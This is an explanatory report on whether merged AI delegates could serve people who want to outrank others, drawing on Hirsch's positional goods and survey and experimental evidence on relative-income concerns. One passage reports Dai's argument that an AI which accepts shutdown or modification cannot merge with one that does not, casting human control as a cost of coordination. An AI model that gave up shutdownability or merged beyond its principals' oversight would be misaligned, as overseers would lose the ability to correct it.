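# Status goals and the merging of AI delegates: can one joint utility function serve people who want to rank above others?

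## What would it mean for AI delegates to merge, and why might status goals stand in the way?

An AI delegate is an AI agent that pursues one person's goals in dealings with other agents. It finds sellers, negotiates, closes deals and checks that the other side keeps to them. Some writers on AI expect capable delegates to merge as well as trade. To merge, delegates would hand what they control to a single agent or bind themselves to act as one. The merged agent would then serve all the people they represent under one agreed measure of success, and would secure every available mutual benefit. Status goals are an awkward case because many people want to rank above others, and no agent can put everyone above everyone else.

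### Principals and delegates

A delegate's *principal* is the person it acts for, just as someone selling a house is the principal of an estate agent. An estate agent on a small commission gains little by holding out for a better price but a lot by selling soon. Economists call the seller's resulting loss an agency cost. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) applies this idea to AI. It defines a delegate's divergence as whatever the delegate in fact maximises minus the principal's welfare, so a perfectly faithful delegate would have a divergence of zero.

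Modest AI delegates already exist. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which copies of Claude, the company's own AI model, bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they would sell, what they might buy and at what price, and the agents then traded without human involvement. In the version of the market whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel versions in which some people got a weaker model without knowing it. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair. Because the volunteers worked for the company that makes the model, their ratings are weaker evidence than the price gap.

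In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) looks forward to agents that represent people faithfully, keep adjusting to their preferences, and negotiate and verify agreements for them at very little cost.

### What a delegate would maximise

A *utility function* gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. A *lottery over outcomes* is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a raffle ticket or a used car that might break down. The utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Because of this rule, the numbers represent more than the order of the person's preferences.

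In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) use an example with a cake. Alice gets utility 0 from no cake, 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. A coin toss for the whole cake has an expected utility of 15 for her, so she would rather have half for certain. She would be indifferent only if her chance of winning the whole cake were two in three. These numbers alone don't show whether Alice or Bob wants cake more, because doubling all of Alice's numbers would leave her choices the same.

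An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* when no change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Leaving a quarter of the cake to go stale is not efficient. Splitting the whole cake in half is efficient, and so is giving Alice all of it, because efficiency rules out waste but doesn't require fairness.

A conflict is *constant-sum* when one side's gain always equals the other's loss. In two versions of the Anthropic market, the same seller sold the same folding bicycle to the same buyer, for $65 when the stronger model represented the seller and $38 when the weaker one did. The $27 difference was a gain for the seller and an equal loss for the buyer. The sale as a whole was not constant-sum, though, because the buyer wanted a bicycle and the seller wanted to get rid of one. Most dealings between people are similar, in that both sides can gain but still have something to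 haggle over.

### Merging

The idea that AIs might merge goes back at least to a mailing-list message by the computer engineer Wei Dai. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, because the new firm's managers and staff still have aims of their own.

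Two AIs can merge by building a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and assets to it. The new AI has no members with private aims, so it avoids the agency costs that a merged company has for as long as it exists. The two AIs only have to verify, while building the new one, that it will maximise what they agreed on. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. Minds that can modify themselves could get the same result by all adopting one common utility function, if a trusted third party checked that everyone had done it. Dai concluded that a society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one was left.

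The weighted sum that the merged agent maximises is the *joint utility function*. The agent will make any available change that leaves one person better off and the other no worse off, as long as the first person's weight is above zero, because the change raises the sum. The weights determine which of the remaining outcomes it chooses. If Alice and Bob have equal weights, the agent halves the cake, because two halves give a total utility of 40 and one whole cake gives 30. If Alice's weight is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2, it gives Alice the whole cake, which scores 24 against 20 for the split.

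A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supports this recipe if the principals share the same beliefs. When they don't, a sum with fixed weights can fall short. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice is 90% sure that an unseen cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Both would like to instruct their agent to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, since each then expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 from an even split. An agent that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't follow that instruction. It would need to weight Alice at two thirds or more to give her the whole red cake, and at one third or less to give Bob the whole green one. The principals in effect want to bet on the colour, and their agent has to shift its weights towards whoever turns out to be right. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary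 mergers*, had already noticed that two AIs that are rational by the standard theory may refuse to merge into a rational successor yet agree to merge into an irrational one.

An AI might be able to let another AI inspect its goals and then replace them with a compromise, if those goals are stored where the other AI can read them. A person can do neither, and a company has to make do with contracts, supervision and pay. Dai returned to the subject in a 2019 forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that humans could live on their savings among far more capable machines, provided the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves. The post also points to a drawback of keeping AIs under control. An AI that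 lets a human shut it down or change it seemingly cannot merge with one that doesn't, or that does so on different terms. So a principal who insists on keeping an off switch may keep her delegate out of the merger.

This argument is about what capable agents could do, and there is not much evidence for it yet. Verifying a successor also doesn't settle how much weight each principal's goals should get, and every delegate has a reason to overstate its principal's case when those weights are set. Present agents struggle with much simpler kinds of cooperation. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), they work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with defined inputs and outputs, but stumble when they have to deal with each other as lasting peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. Two delegates with different principals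 are in roughly that situation. The finding is about the models of 2026, though, and the case for merging rests on what later models could do.

### Is there a utility function to merge?

The usual objection to merging is that AI systems may have no explicit utility functions. Whatever steers a language model is somewhere in a large neural network, and nobody can simply extract it and average it with another model's.

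Researchers have tested the weaker claim that the models choose *as if* they had such a function. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that they increasingly do. When forced to choose between states of the world, larger models answered more consistently, had fewer cyclic preferences (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x), and made choices that a fitted utility function predicted more accurately.

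Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, put that to a harder test. They note that it is easy to fit a function to a fixed set of answers, and that what matters is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. They took statements from the earlier work and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle, and kept the 100 ladders that passed their checks. Models then chose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model prefers A to B, it should choose an improved A over B at least as often, so the win rate should never fall on the way up the ladder. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the win rate met this condition in 41.3% of cases with reasoning off and 58.6% with reasoning on. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better in both conditions, at 54.1% and 74.3%. The criterion is strict, since one small dip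 anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure, but the results still give reason to doubt that these models are utility maximisers.

Delegates without a written-out utility function could still merge by negotiating over a successor and building one whose behaviour is a compromise. But the lack of such a function weakens the claim that merging would be easy to carry out and verify, which was the main reason to expect AIs to merge where companies hesitate.

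Delegates have a further problem. Dai imagined AIs merging to pursue their own goals, but a delegate pursues the goals of a person, who has never written down a utility function either. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees after a five-minute chat with each about their reading. When the agents predicted how their person would rank ten books, they put 61% of the pairs in the right order, compared with about half for random guessing. The agents traded well, and most of the market's shortfall came from what they did not know about the people they represented. Merging removes the agency costs between delegates but not those between each person and her delegate, so a merged agent built on the delegates' inaccurate predictions would maximise the wrong thing.

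### Ana and Ben

An example without these practical problems can isolate the effect of status on merging. Ana and Ben are neighbours, and each has a capable delegate with a divergence of zero. The delegates can verify whatever they build, and Ana and Ben agree about the facts, so they have nothing to bet on. Both want comforts such as a warm house, a good doctor and less time at work. Each also wants to rank above the other.

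The delegates can do a lot to improve the neighbours' comfort. They can buy together, avoid duplicating work and share things that only one household needs at a time, and each of these steps can leave both neighbours better off. If the delegates merge, the new agent will find and take all such steps.

Rank is different because Ana can stand above Ben only if Ben stands below Ana, and nothing an agent builds or buys can change this. Suppose being on top adds 10 to a person's utility and being below adds nothing. The total is then 10 whether Ana is on top, Ben is on top, or they toss a coin for the top place, which gives each an expected 5. The conflict is constant-sum, so every way of resolving it is already Pareto-efficient.

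A *positional goal* is one whose satisfaction depends on how a person stands relative to others. Ana and Ben have the purest kind, a *pure rank goal*, which is the wish to stand above someone for its own sake, whatever else one has. It is closely related to the scarcity that the economist Fred Hirsch described in his account of positional goods. Such a goal matters even if the delegates are not vain themselves, because a faithful delegate will try to put its principal on top if that is what she wants, and the more faithful it is, the harder it will try.

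So the usual reason to merge doesn't apply to the neighbours' wish to outrank each other. That wish may also interfere with their other goals, because people often judge rank by comfort, such as the size of a house. An arrangement that makes Ana's life much more comfortable and Ben's a little more comfortable may not be a gain for Ben, because it puts him below her.

But Ben could agree to a merger that doesn't give him everything he wants, as long as he does better with it than without it. Fighting Ana for the top place could leave him with much less comfort.

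Can a joint utility function serve two people who each want something only one of them can have? Would their delegates still compete over who ranks above whom if they had settled everything else?

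## What did Hirsch mean by positional goods, and which kinds leave a lasting conflict?

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), Fred Hirsch used the term *positional goods* for things that can't go to everyone, such as a higher rank than one's neighbour, houses by the sea, jobs at the top of large firms and paintings by Vermeer. He never defined the term precisely, and economists and philosophers have since used it for rather different things. The differences matter for delegates because a merged agent could remove the conflict over some positional goods but could do very little about the conflict over others.

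### The material and the positional economy

Hirsch divided the economy in two. In the *material economy*, producers can keep getting more out of each hour of work without making the product worse. For example, some people who want a fridge may not have one yet, but factories will go on making more fridges at lower cost. The *positional economy* consists of goods, services, jobs and social relationships whose scarcity is harder to overcome, or that get worse as more people use them.

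Hirsch built on the economist Roy Harrod, who asked in 1958 whether growth could ever leave people with nothing more to want. Harrod defined *democratic wealth* as whatever everyone could in principle have, and *oligarchic wealth* as satisfactions that only a minority could enjoy, such as a home in the choicest part of New York or a mansion that needs a large staff. Hirsch equated this distinction with his own. The philosopher Tyssedal (2025), who tries to recover Hirsch's meaning in *What is a positional good?*, points out that the two don't quite match. A congested road is positional for Hirsch, but a second road may relieve it one day. And even if factories could make more of something, not everyone will necessarily get it.

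Hirsch gave three reasons why the supply of a good might not keep up with demand. The first is physical, since nobody can make another Old Master or another stretch of wild coast. The second is *direct social scarcity*, where people enjoy a thing because few others have it, so making more of it spoils it. Hirsch put status symbols in this group and attributed their appeal to envy, emulation and pride. The third is *incidental social scarcity*, where people enjoy the thing for itself but get in each other's way. An undiscovered holiday spot may stay as beautiful as ever after crowds find it, but it loses the seclusion they came for. Hirsch also put leadership in this third group, because he thought people enjoyed it less when they had to share it.

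These sources of scarcity often overlap. Rare paintings make good status symbols because nobody can paint more of them, and something nobody used to want can become scarce when fashions change.

When too many people want such a good, the result depends on who controls access to it. If nobody does, it gets crowded. For example, families move to a suburb to be near the country, and then another suburb is built beyond theirs and cuts them off from it. Where there are property rights or zoning rules, the good goes to the highest bidders, as land for holiday homes does. For top jobs, Hirsch described increasingly strict screening. As more candidates stay in education longer, employers ask for more education, and people spend extra years qualifying for the same jobs. Success in a bidding war or a job search depends on how a person's money or qualifications compare with other people's, which is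 presumably why Hirsch chose the word "positional". He also thought these processes waste a lot of effort.

### Three definitions

Tyssedal concludes that Hirsch's positional goods are *fixed-supply goods*, meaning scarce goods whose supply cannot be increased much, if at all, for at least some years without a loss of quality. People need not care about status for a good to be positional in this sense. One of Hirsch's examples is the foreshore that gives access to the sea. It is positional because there is little of it and many people want it, even if none of them minds what the others have.

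Most economists follow Robert Frank instead. For Frank, a good is positional if its value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with others in the same category, as a suit's or a house's may. These are *comparative goods*. Tyssedal's example is a pair of headphones that sounds worse once its owner has tried a newer pair. Factories can make as many headphones as people want, so headphones don't fit Hirsch's definition, just as the foreshore doesn't fit Frank's. But both definitions cover the top place in any ranking, because only one house can be the largest in the street, however many large houses builders put up.

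Philosophers mostly use a third definition, which Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift proposed in 2006. They call a good positional if its value to a person depends on that person's place in its distribution. Their main examples are education, legal representation and political influence, which people use to win something else. Their definition also covers health, because a healthy candidate has an edge over a sick one when competing for a job. Health isn't a comparative good in Frank's sense, since people value it mainly for its own sake and their spending on it follows the pattern typical of goods they don't compare. It doesn't fit Hirsch's definition either, because one person's recovery doesn't use up anyone else's. The headphones don't fit Brighouse and Swift's definition, because hearing a better pair spoils them regardless of where they rank among other people's headphones.

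High social status fits all three definitions, which may be why people so easily take the whole class to be about status.

### Which conflicts merging would remove

Suppose Ana and Ben's delegates have merged, and both neighbours want the only cabin on a stretch of coast for the ten weeks of summer. Each values the first week in the cabin at 10, the second at 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. If Ana gets the whole summer, total utility is 55. If they get five weeks each, each has 40 and the total is 80. Nobody can build a second cabin, but the merged agent can still raise total utility by splitting the summer, which it can't do with the neighbours' rank.

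Hirsch called competition for positional goods a zero-sum game. Tyssedal corrects him by noting that a nearly fixed supply can grow a little, as when a suburb adds a few houses. The cabin suggests a further correction, because its supply is completely fixed but the benefit people get from it depends on how they share it. They can also pay each other. If Ben would rather have a bigger garden, Ana can take all ten weeks and help pay for it. One household can lend a painting to the other, or they can hold a lottery for it and give the loser something else.

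Hirsch suggested spreading positional goods around, and his son Donald considered how that might work in a reflection written 25 years after the book, in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*. A city could give every resident a voucher for the same amount of scarce road space, and countries could receive rights to emit carbon in proportion to their populations. The holders could then trade them. Donald Hirsch expected poorer people and countries to sell, because they would have more pressing material needs. He wasn't sure whether this mattered, but he thought it might for carbon, because producing almost any essential good involves emissions.

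A merged agent would face the same difficulty. If Ben starts with much less than Ana, or has a lower weight in the joint utility function, he will probably not get the cabin. That is a real conflict, but it is the ordinary conflict over who gets how much, which people also have about money.

Crowding is easier to deal with, since nobody wants it. Hirsch blamed it on what he called the "tyranny of small decisions", in which each person chooses sensibly for themselves but the result is worse than if they had coordinated. An agent acting for all the visitors to a beach can limit the numbers and let people take turns.

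Goods that people want only as a means to win something else are different. Tyssedal imagines ten people and three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. Brighouse and Swift held that reducing the education of the most educated makes the less educated better off in at least one respect. Tyssedal, following earlier critics, disagrees. If the gaps shrink but the order stays the same, the same three people get the jobs. If everyone has exactly the same education, it no longer helps anyone get a job, so employers have to choose in some other way, and there are still only three jobs.

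This weakens the case for levelling down but strengthens the case for merging. An agent that served all ten people could allocate the jobs directly, by talent or by lottery, and compensate the seven who missed out. Nobody would then have a reason to stay in school just to beat the others. Likewise, two neighbours with a boundary dispute don't each need a better lawyer than the other if one agent settles it for both. Merging ends the contest for the means, but the conflict over the jobs themselves remains. If people want the jobs for the salary or the interesting work, the agent can share these out or compensate those who go without, but it can't do that for people who want to be the boss because it puts them above the others.

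This has two limits. First, people have other uses for the same goods. Donald Hirsch argued that education is never purely positional because a broadly educated workforce makes the whole economy more productive, and Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, argues that the allegedly positional aspects of education and wealth are not positional at all. A merged agent would have no reason to cut back schooling that people enjoy or that makes them better at their work. Second, the merger has to include everyone who is competing. If an eleventh candidate stays outside it, the agent still has a reason to keep its own candidates ahead of her.

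People who buy comparative goods may want to match others or to outdo them. Tyssedal notes that people often buy these goods just to stay level with their peers, or because their surroundings set a standard for what is good enough. Two equal houses will satisfy Ana and Ben if each wants a house no worse than the other's, but no pair of houses will satisfy both if each wants the better one. Brighouse and Swift's argument also has more force for comparative goods than for schooling. Cass, in a 2023 paper, finds it particularly compelling for people's status as citizens. This makes sense because, when the good is status itself, bringing down the people above you does improve your position.

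Freiman opens his paper with a story, taken from a 1999 book by Pinker, about the soprano Maria Callas. She demanded that every opera house pay her one dollar more than its second-highest-paid singer. Callas may have had practical reasons, such as her reputation with other houses, but taken at face value her demand is a pure rank goal. A house could have met it on a tiny budget, as long as its next-highest-paid singer earned a dollar less.

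If a second soprano with the same clause joins the company, and Callas earns *a* while her rival earns *b*, the house needs both *a* = *b* + 1 and *b* = *a* + 1, which together require 0 = 2. Neither more money nor a cleverer agent can remove this contradiction. The sopranos' wishes conflict whatever resources exist, because each is partly about the other's pay. Ana's wish to spend the summer in the cabin isn't about Ben, and it conflicts with his only because there is one cabin.

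A delegate could find out which kind of conflict it faces by asking its principal, Ana, how she would feel if an identical cabin appeared next door and went to Ben. If she only wanted the sea, she wouldn't mind and might be glad of the company. If she minds, she partly valued having something Ben lacked. Many scarce things probably appeal for both reasons, since scarcity makes them good status symbols. A merged agent could share out the value that comes from the sea, but the conflict over the value that comes from Ben's not having a cabin would remain.

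### Does abundance leave only positional wants?

Hirsch thought that economic growth makes positional conflicts more important. Once most people have enough food, clothing and shelter, they begin to want things like suburban homes, land for leisure, superior jobs and marks of status. Growth can't supply these to everyone, so people are disappointed and quarrel again about distribution, because a larger output no longer makes everyone better off. According to the abstract of Hirsch's chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, people will go on wanting distinction, exclusivity and positions of leadership however much an economy grows.

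*Social Macroeconomics* (2019) reaches a related conclusion with a different argument. In its model, technical progress makes market goods cheaper but does little for friendship and other close relationships, which take time however rich people are. People in the model therefore narrow their social groups and put more effort into seeking status, mainly between groups. Because the result follows from these assumptions, it is more a reason to take Hirsch's claim seriously than evidence that he was right.

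Gershuny's *Standing on each other's shoulders?* (1978) challenged the idea that growth amounts to no more than a rise in the price of scarce positional goods. Lee, in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, complains that Hirsch saw positional goods everywhere. There can only be 500 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, but the number of companies and of good jobs in them isn't fixed. People can also opt out. Lee thinks those who can't afford Manhattan should learn to live fulfilling lives in Minneapolis. This seems right for anyone who wants a pleasant city or an interesting job. It is less help to someone who wants rank itself, because opting out means giving up that goal.

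Philip Hirsch, another of Fred's sons, raises a different doubt in the University of Ferrara collection. After working in rural Southeast Asia for some twenty years, he observed that education there, as in East Asia, had perhaps been positional for longer than in Europe or North America. So positional wants depend on culture as well as affluence. He also thought advertising both reflects these wants and helps create them.

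Advanced AI has given the argument a new form. Stevenson's *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* quotes advocates who promise "radical abundance" and even "no scarcity". Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that scarcity will remain, but of different things. When machines make ordinary products cheap, people will spend more on what machines can't make plentiful, including status, exclusivity and the involvement of particular human beings. He expects these wants to be hard to satisfy because they are comparative. Alfano and Maffettone (2025) argue similarly in *A world without work?* that new technology need not reduce the demand for human labour in the long run, provided that people still care about status.

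In experiments by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, people's willingness to pay for a product roughly doubled when they learned that a randomly chosen group would be unable to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off to anyone. In a second study, by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. A print by a human artist gained 44% in value if it was the only copy, while one made with AI gained 21%. We can't infer from bids for small items how much of its spending a very rich society would put toward exclusivity. But the results suggest that some people value a thing more because others have to go without it, and a merged agent could not give everyone something that others lack.

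A few people in history already had everything material. Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, describes the duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV who spent much of his life on disputes over who could use a certain heraldic emblem, or whether magistrates could wear certain headgear in the presence of dukes. She also discusses a study of upper-class women in a Midwestern city in 1984. They sat on the boards of charities and hardly minded whether this achieved anything, because it helped to keep their social circle in order, with themselves on top. Neither case cleanly tests what abundance does to people, because the courtiers were born into centuries of feudal ceremony, as Collier says, and the women lived on money from their husbands' jobs.

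The most serious objection to the abundance argument comes from Philip Trammell's essay for Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Trammell thinks that when one good stays scarce and everything else becomes plentiful, people rarely end up spending nearly all their money on the scarce one, although simple models predict they will. He argues that its high price encourages people to invent substitutes. Coca-Cola Original had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, although its maker could always restrict the supply. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would have all the horses and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people came to spend it on things like cars and smartphones, which nobody had yet thought of.

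If Trammell is right, people would keep finding new things to want, so positional wants would not be the only ones left unmet under abundance. Even if he is wrong, much of what stayed scarce would be land, artefacts and other people's time, which delegates can divide, rotate or trade. To estimate how much conflict would survive a merger, one therefore has to know how much of people's spending on scarce goods is about being ahead of someone, not just how much they spend in total.

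Substitutes don't help when people want rank itself. A new drink can replace Coca-Cola, but if Ana wants to rank above Ben, no invention can replace that. Forethought's essay predicts that the rich will increasingly compete for status through investment rather than land or servants, in the purest case over who is richest. A person who only wants to be richer than her rival never has enough, because the rival can always add more. According to the essay, two such people could in principle drive labour's share of the economy to zero once machines can build more machines without human help.

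## How much do people care about standing above others?

No merged agent could serve two people who each want only to be richer than the other, but such people may be rare. Most people who want a high income also want to buy things with it. Economists have tried to find out how much of the value of income comes from having more than others by asking people to choose between imaginary societies, comparing the happiness of people with richer and poorer neighbours, and telling employees where to find a list of their colleagues' salaries.

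### Alpha

The usual measure is *alpha* (α), or the *degree of positionality*. In its simplest form, a person's utility is

U = y − αm

where y is her own income and m is the average income of others. Rearranging gives

U = (1 − α)y + α(y − m)

so a share 1 − α of the value of an extra dollar comes from the dollar itself, and a share α comes from moving ahead of the average. Someone with an alpha of 0 ignores what others earn, and someone with an alpha of 1 cares only about the gap.

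Suppose Ana's alpha is 0.4. If she alone gets a $100 raise, her utility rises by 100. If everyone gets the same raise, it rises by 60. If everyone except Ana gets it, her utility falls by 40, although her own pay hasn't changed.

Alpha concerns a person's distance from an average, so it is only a rough guide to pure rank goals. A second extra dollar would not have improved Maria Callas's rank, but a person with an alpha of 1 would always want a bigger lead.

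### Choosing between imaginary societies

In the best-known survey, from 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked American students to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half preferred to earn $50,000.

This preference is less extreme than it sounds. An alpha of 0.29 is enough for someone to give up half their income to be ahead, because 50 − 25α is greater than 100 − 200α whenever α is above 50/175. Solnick and Hemenway also offered a choice between one week of vacation when others had none and two weeks when others had four. According to *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001), an alpha above 0.25 is enough to choose the single week, yet only 20%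 did. People seem to care much less about being ahead of others in vacation than in income.

One question shows only whether a person's alpha is above or below some value, so Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002), in *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, asked Swedish students a series of questions. The students imagined a grandchild and chose the society in which the grandchild would be most content. For example, the grandchild might earn $2,500 a month where the average was $3,000, or $2,300 where the average was $2,000. A person is indifferent between these when 2,500 − 3,000α equals 2,300 − 2,000α, which makes alpha 0.2. Choosing the poorer society therefore implies an alpha above 0.2, and further questions with other incomes can narrow the range. Imagining a grandchild is meant to help people set aside their present circumstances,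 and the researchers assume that people still answer from their own preferences.

On average, the students cared strongly about their relative income and were also fairly averse to inequality. These attitudes are compatible, since someone can dislike a wide spread of incomes and still want to be in the upper half of it.

Alpizar and colleagues put similar questions to 325 students in Costa Rica, and added cars, housing, insurance and vacation, which the grandchild's employer would provide. In *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?*, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007) surveyed a random sample of Swedish adults. In *Positional Concerns through the Life Cycle*, Akay and Martinsson (2012) later analysed the Swedish answers by age. The average alphas were as follows.

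| | Costa Rican students | Swedish adults |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Cars | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Housing | 0.51 | – |
| Insurance | 0.37 | – |
| Vacation | 0.36 | – |
| Leisure (working hours) | – | 0.29 |

Cars and houses score as more positional than insurance and time off, as one would expect if people mainly compare what they can see. Carlsson and colleagues found that car safety, which onlookers can't see, was not very positional either. In Solnick and Hemenway's surveys, physical attractiveness, intelligence and a supervisor's praise were among the most positional goods. Health and safety were among the least, according to *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that collects such results.

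Insurance and vacation score surprisingly high. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that a questionnaire may exaggerate how much people compare their insurance in ordinary life, because it states what others have and so makes every good equally visible.

Survey results differ on who cares most. In Costa Rica, women cared more than men, and students of economics, law and social science cared more than students of technology and natural science. Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey found no significant effect of age, gender or income. In Sweden, alpha for income averaged 0.50 among people under 40 and 0.60 among those over 60, but each age group had only about 30 people per question, and the margins of error overlap.

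### Above the others, or just not below them?

Someone who hates being poorer than her neighbours and someone who loves being richer than them can have the same alpha, because the formula gives the same value to rising from $100 below the average to the average as to rising from the average to $100 above it. But an equal division would satisfy only the first person.

The Swedish survey doesn't distinguish between these people. In each version of its income question, the imaginary relative earned 10% less than the average in one society and 10% more in the other. Respondents who chose the poorer society may have wanted their relative to rank above others or to avoid falling below them. Neither survey offered a society where everyone earned the same, an option that would have helped separate the two motives.

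An experiment at the University of California gives better evidence. In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the pay of California's public employees on a searchable website. For *Inequality at Work* (2011), Card, Mas and colleagues emailed a random group of employees on three campuses to ask whether they knew about the site. A few days later they surveyed all employees on those campuses about their pay, their job and their plans. The email raised the share of employees who had used the site from 20% to nearly 50%, and four fifths of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

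Employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied with their pay and their work, and more likely to say they would look for another job. The effect was mostly among the lowest-paid quarter. Employees above the median became no more satisfied. A person's rank within the department mattered more than the size of the pay gap.

The email led only about 30% of recipients to visit the site, so the effect on someone who looked was probably more than three times the average difference between the groups. But only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and the better-paid may have gained nothing because they already assumed they were doing well. Still, if people mainly wanted to be ahead, one would expect at least some of the better-paid to be pleased to find that they were.

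The economist Ilyana Kuziemko and her colleagues found something similar in the laboratory and called it *last-place aversion*. People whom the experimenters had placed last in a group's earnings chose gambles that might move them up, while people in other positions turned the same gambles down. In another game, participants could give money to the person one rank above them or one rank below. Those in second-to-last place were the most likely to give it to the person above, which kept them from falling into last place.

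Solnick's later work is more consistent with people wanting to be ahead. The University of Vermont, where she teaches, summed it up by saying that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses". People like this don't want to be far ahead, but equality wouldn't quite satisfy them.

### Neighbours, tax records and lottery winners

Surveys about imaginary societies show what people think would make someone content. Another approach is to measure how content people are when others around them earn more. *Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer 2004) uses a survey that interviewed about 10,000 Americans in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s, asking them to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. It matches their answers with average earnings in their local areas, which had around 150,000 inhabitants each.

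In Luttmer's simplest calculation, a rise in a household's own income went with a gain in happiness, and the same percentage rise in the local average went with an equally large loss. Equal effects would mean that only relative income matters, but surveys measure income imprecisely, which makes the effect of own income look smaller than it is. When he predicted each household's income from its members' industries and occupations, the effect of own income was about three times as large as in his main estimate, and larger than the effect of neighbours' earnings. So people would probably feel better off if everyone's income rose by the same percentage, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

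This pattern could arise even if nobody minded their neighbours' money. People in rich areas might expect more before they call themselves happy. Luttmer therefore also looked at more concrete signs of distress, such as how often people worried about money or quarrelled with their spouse, and concluded that differences in what people mean by "happy" did not explain his results. Cheerful people might also tend to live in poorer places. When he followed the same people over time, the effect was about as large, but the evidence for it was weaker and significant only at the 10% level.

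Norwegian tax records became easy to search online in 2001, which let anyone find out what others earned without changing the incomes themselves. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, Ricardo Perez-Truglia found in a 2020 paper that this widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. A wider gap could mean that the rich felt better, that the poor felt worse, or both. Norwegians could also expect their neighbours to look them up, so the result combines the effect of knowing one's own rank with the effect of others knowing it.

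Not every study finds that people mind when others are richer. Card and colleagues mention work by Peter Kuhn and others in which people did not become less happy when their neighbours won the lottery. Perhaps people don't see a lottery win as a sign of status, or perhaps one winner on the street hardly changes the group they compare themselves with. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that all gains by neighbours do the same harm. In Costa Rica, 22% of the students preferred the society with the richer population when their grandchild would earn the same in both.

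### Do people want rank for itself?

Other people's incomes can matter for practical reasons. A salary list shows an employee what she might earn one day, and rank can bring respect, a better choice of friends, or influence. A merged agent might be able to provide many of these things directly.

Low-paid staff in California became less satisfied when they learned how much their colleagues earned. If people treated colleagues' pay as a forecast of their own, the low-paid staff should have been glad and the high-paid staff disappointed. The result counts against the forecast explanation, though not decisively. One of the paper's referees pointed out that a worker might expect higher pay and still be less satisfied because she would have to go through an unpleasant negotiation to get it.

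In Germany, some people do seem to take others' incomes as a sign of what they may earn themselves. Akay and Martinsson studied about 150,000 survey responses from 1984 to 2009 and compared people with others of similar age and education in the same region. People were generally less satisfied with their lives when this group earned more, but among people in their twenties the effect was absent or even reversed. Economists call gaining hope from others' progress the *tunnel effect*, after drivers in a tunnel traffic jam who cheer up when the next lane starts to move, because theirs may be next. The effect of others' incomes on satisfaction became more negative with age, as one would expect if older people have fewer promotions ahead of them.

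Comparison with neighbours explains Luttmer's data better than most of the practical explanations do. Rich neighbours might push up housing costs, but the effect was no different for renters and homeowners. It was stronger among people who socialised more with their neighbours, but not among those who socialised more with friends elsewhere. It came mainly from dissatisfaction with money rather than family life. People reacted to the earnings of neighbours with the same level of education as their own, but hardly at all to those of other neighbours.

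Even so, someone who feels poor among rich neighbours may not care about rank for its own sake. Their houses may have raised her standard for a decent house, just as trying better headphones can make an old pair disappointing. Or she may want respect and get less of it from them. Happiness scores fall in both cases, as they do when people care about rank itself.

An experiment that Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald published in 2001 comes closest to isolating rank. Participants could destroy other participants' money, but had to give up some of their own to do it. Most destroyed some, and richer participants lost more than poorer ones. Destroying a stranger's money in a laboratory doesn't get anyone a better job or house. The anonymous buyers in Imas and Madarász's experiments had little practical reason to want exclusivity either.

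But people may destroy a rich person's winnings for reasons other than wanting to be above him. The participants may have thought he didn't deserve the money or wanted a fairer distribution. Someone who wants a fair distribution will stop once the gap has closed, while someone who only wants to rank higher will go on until she is ahead. Participants may also destroy money partly because it is the most interesting option the experiment gives them.

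### Does anyone come close to an alpha of 1?

If everyone had an alpha of 1, the conflict over income would be constant-sum. The survey averages are well below that, at about 0.3 to 0.6. But an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone cares moderately about relative income, or that half the people care only about it and the other half not at all. The survey answers look more like a mixture of extremes.

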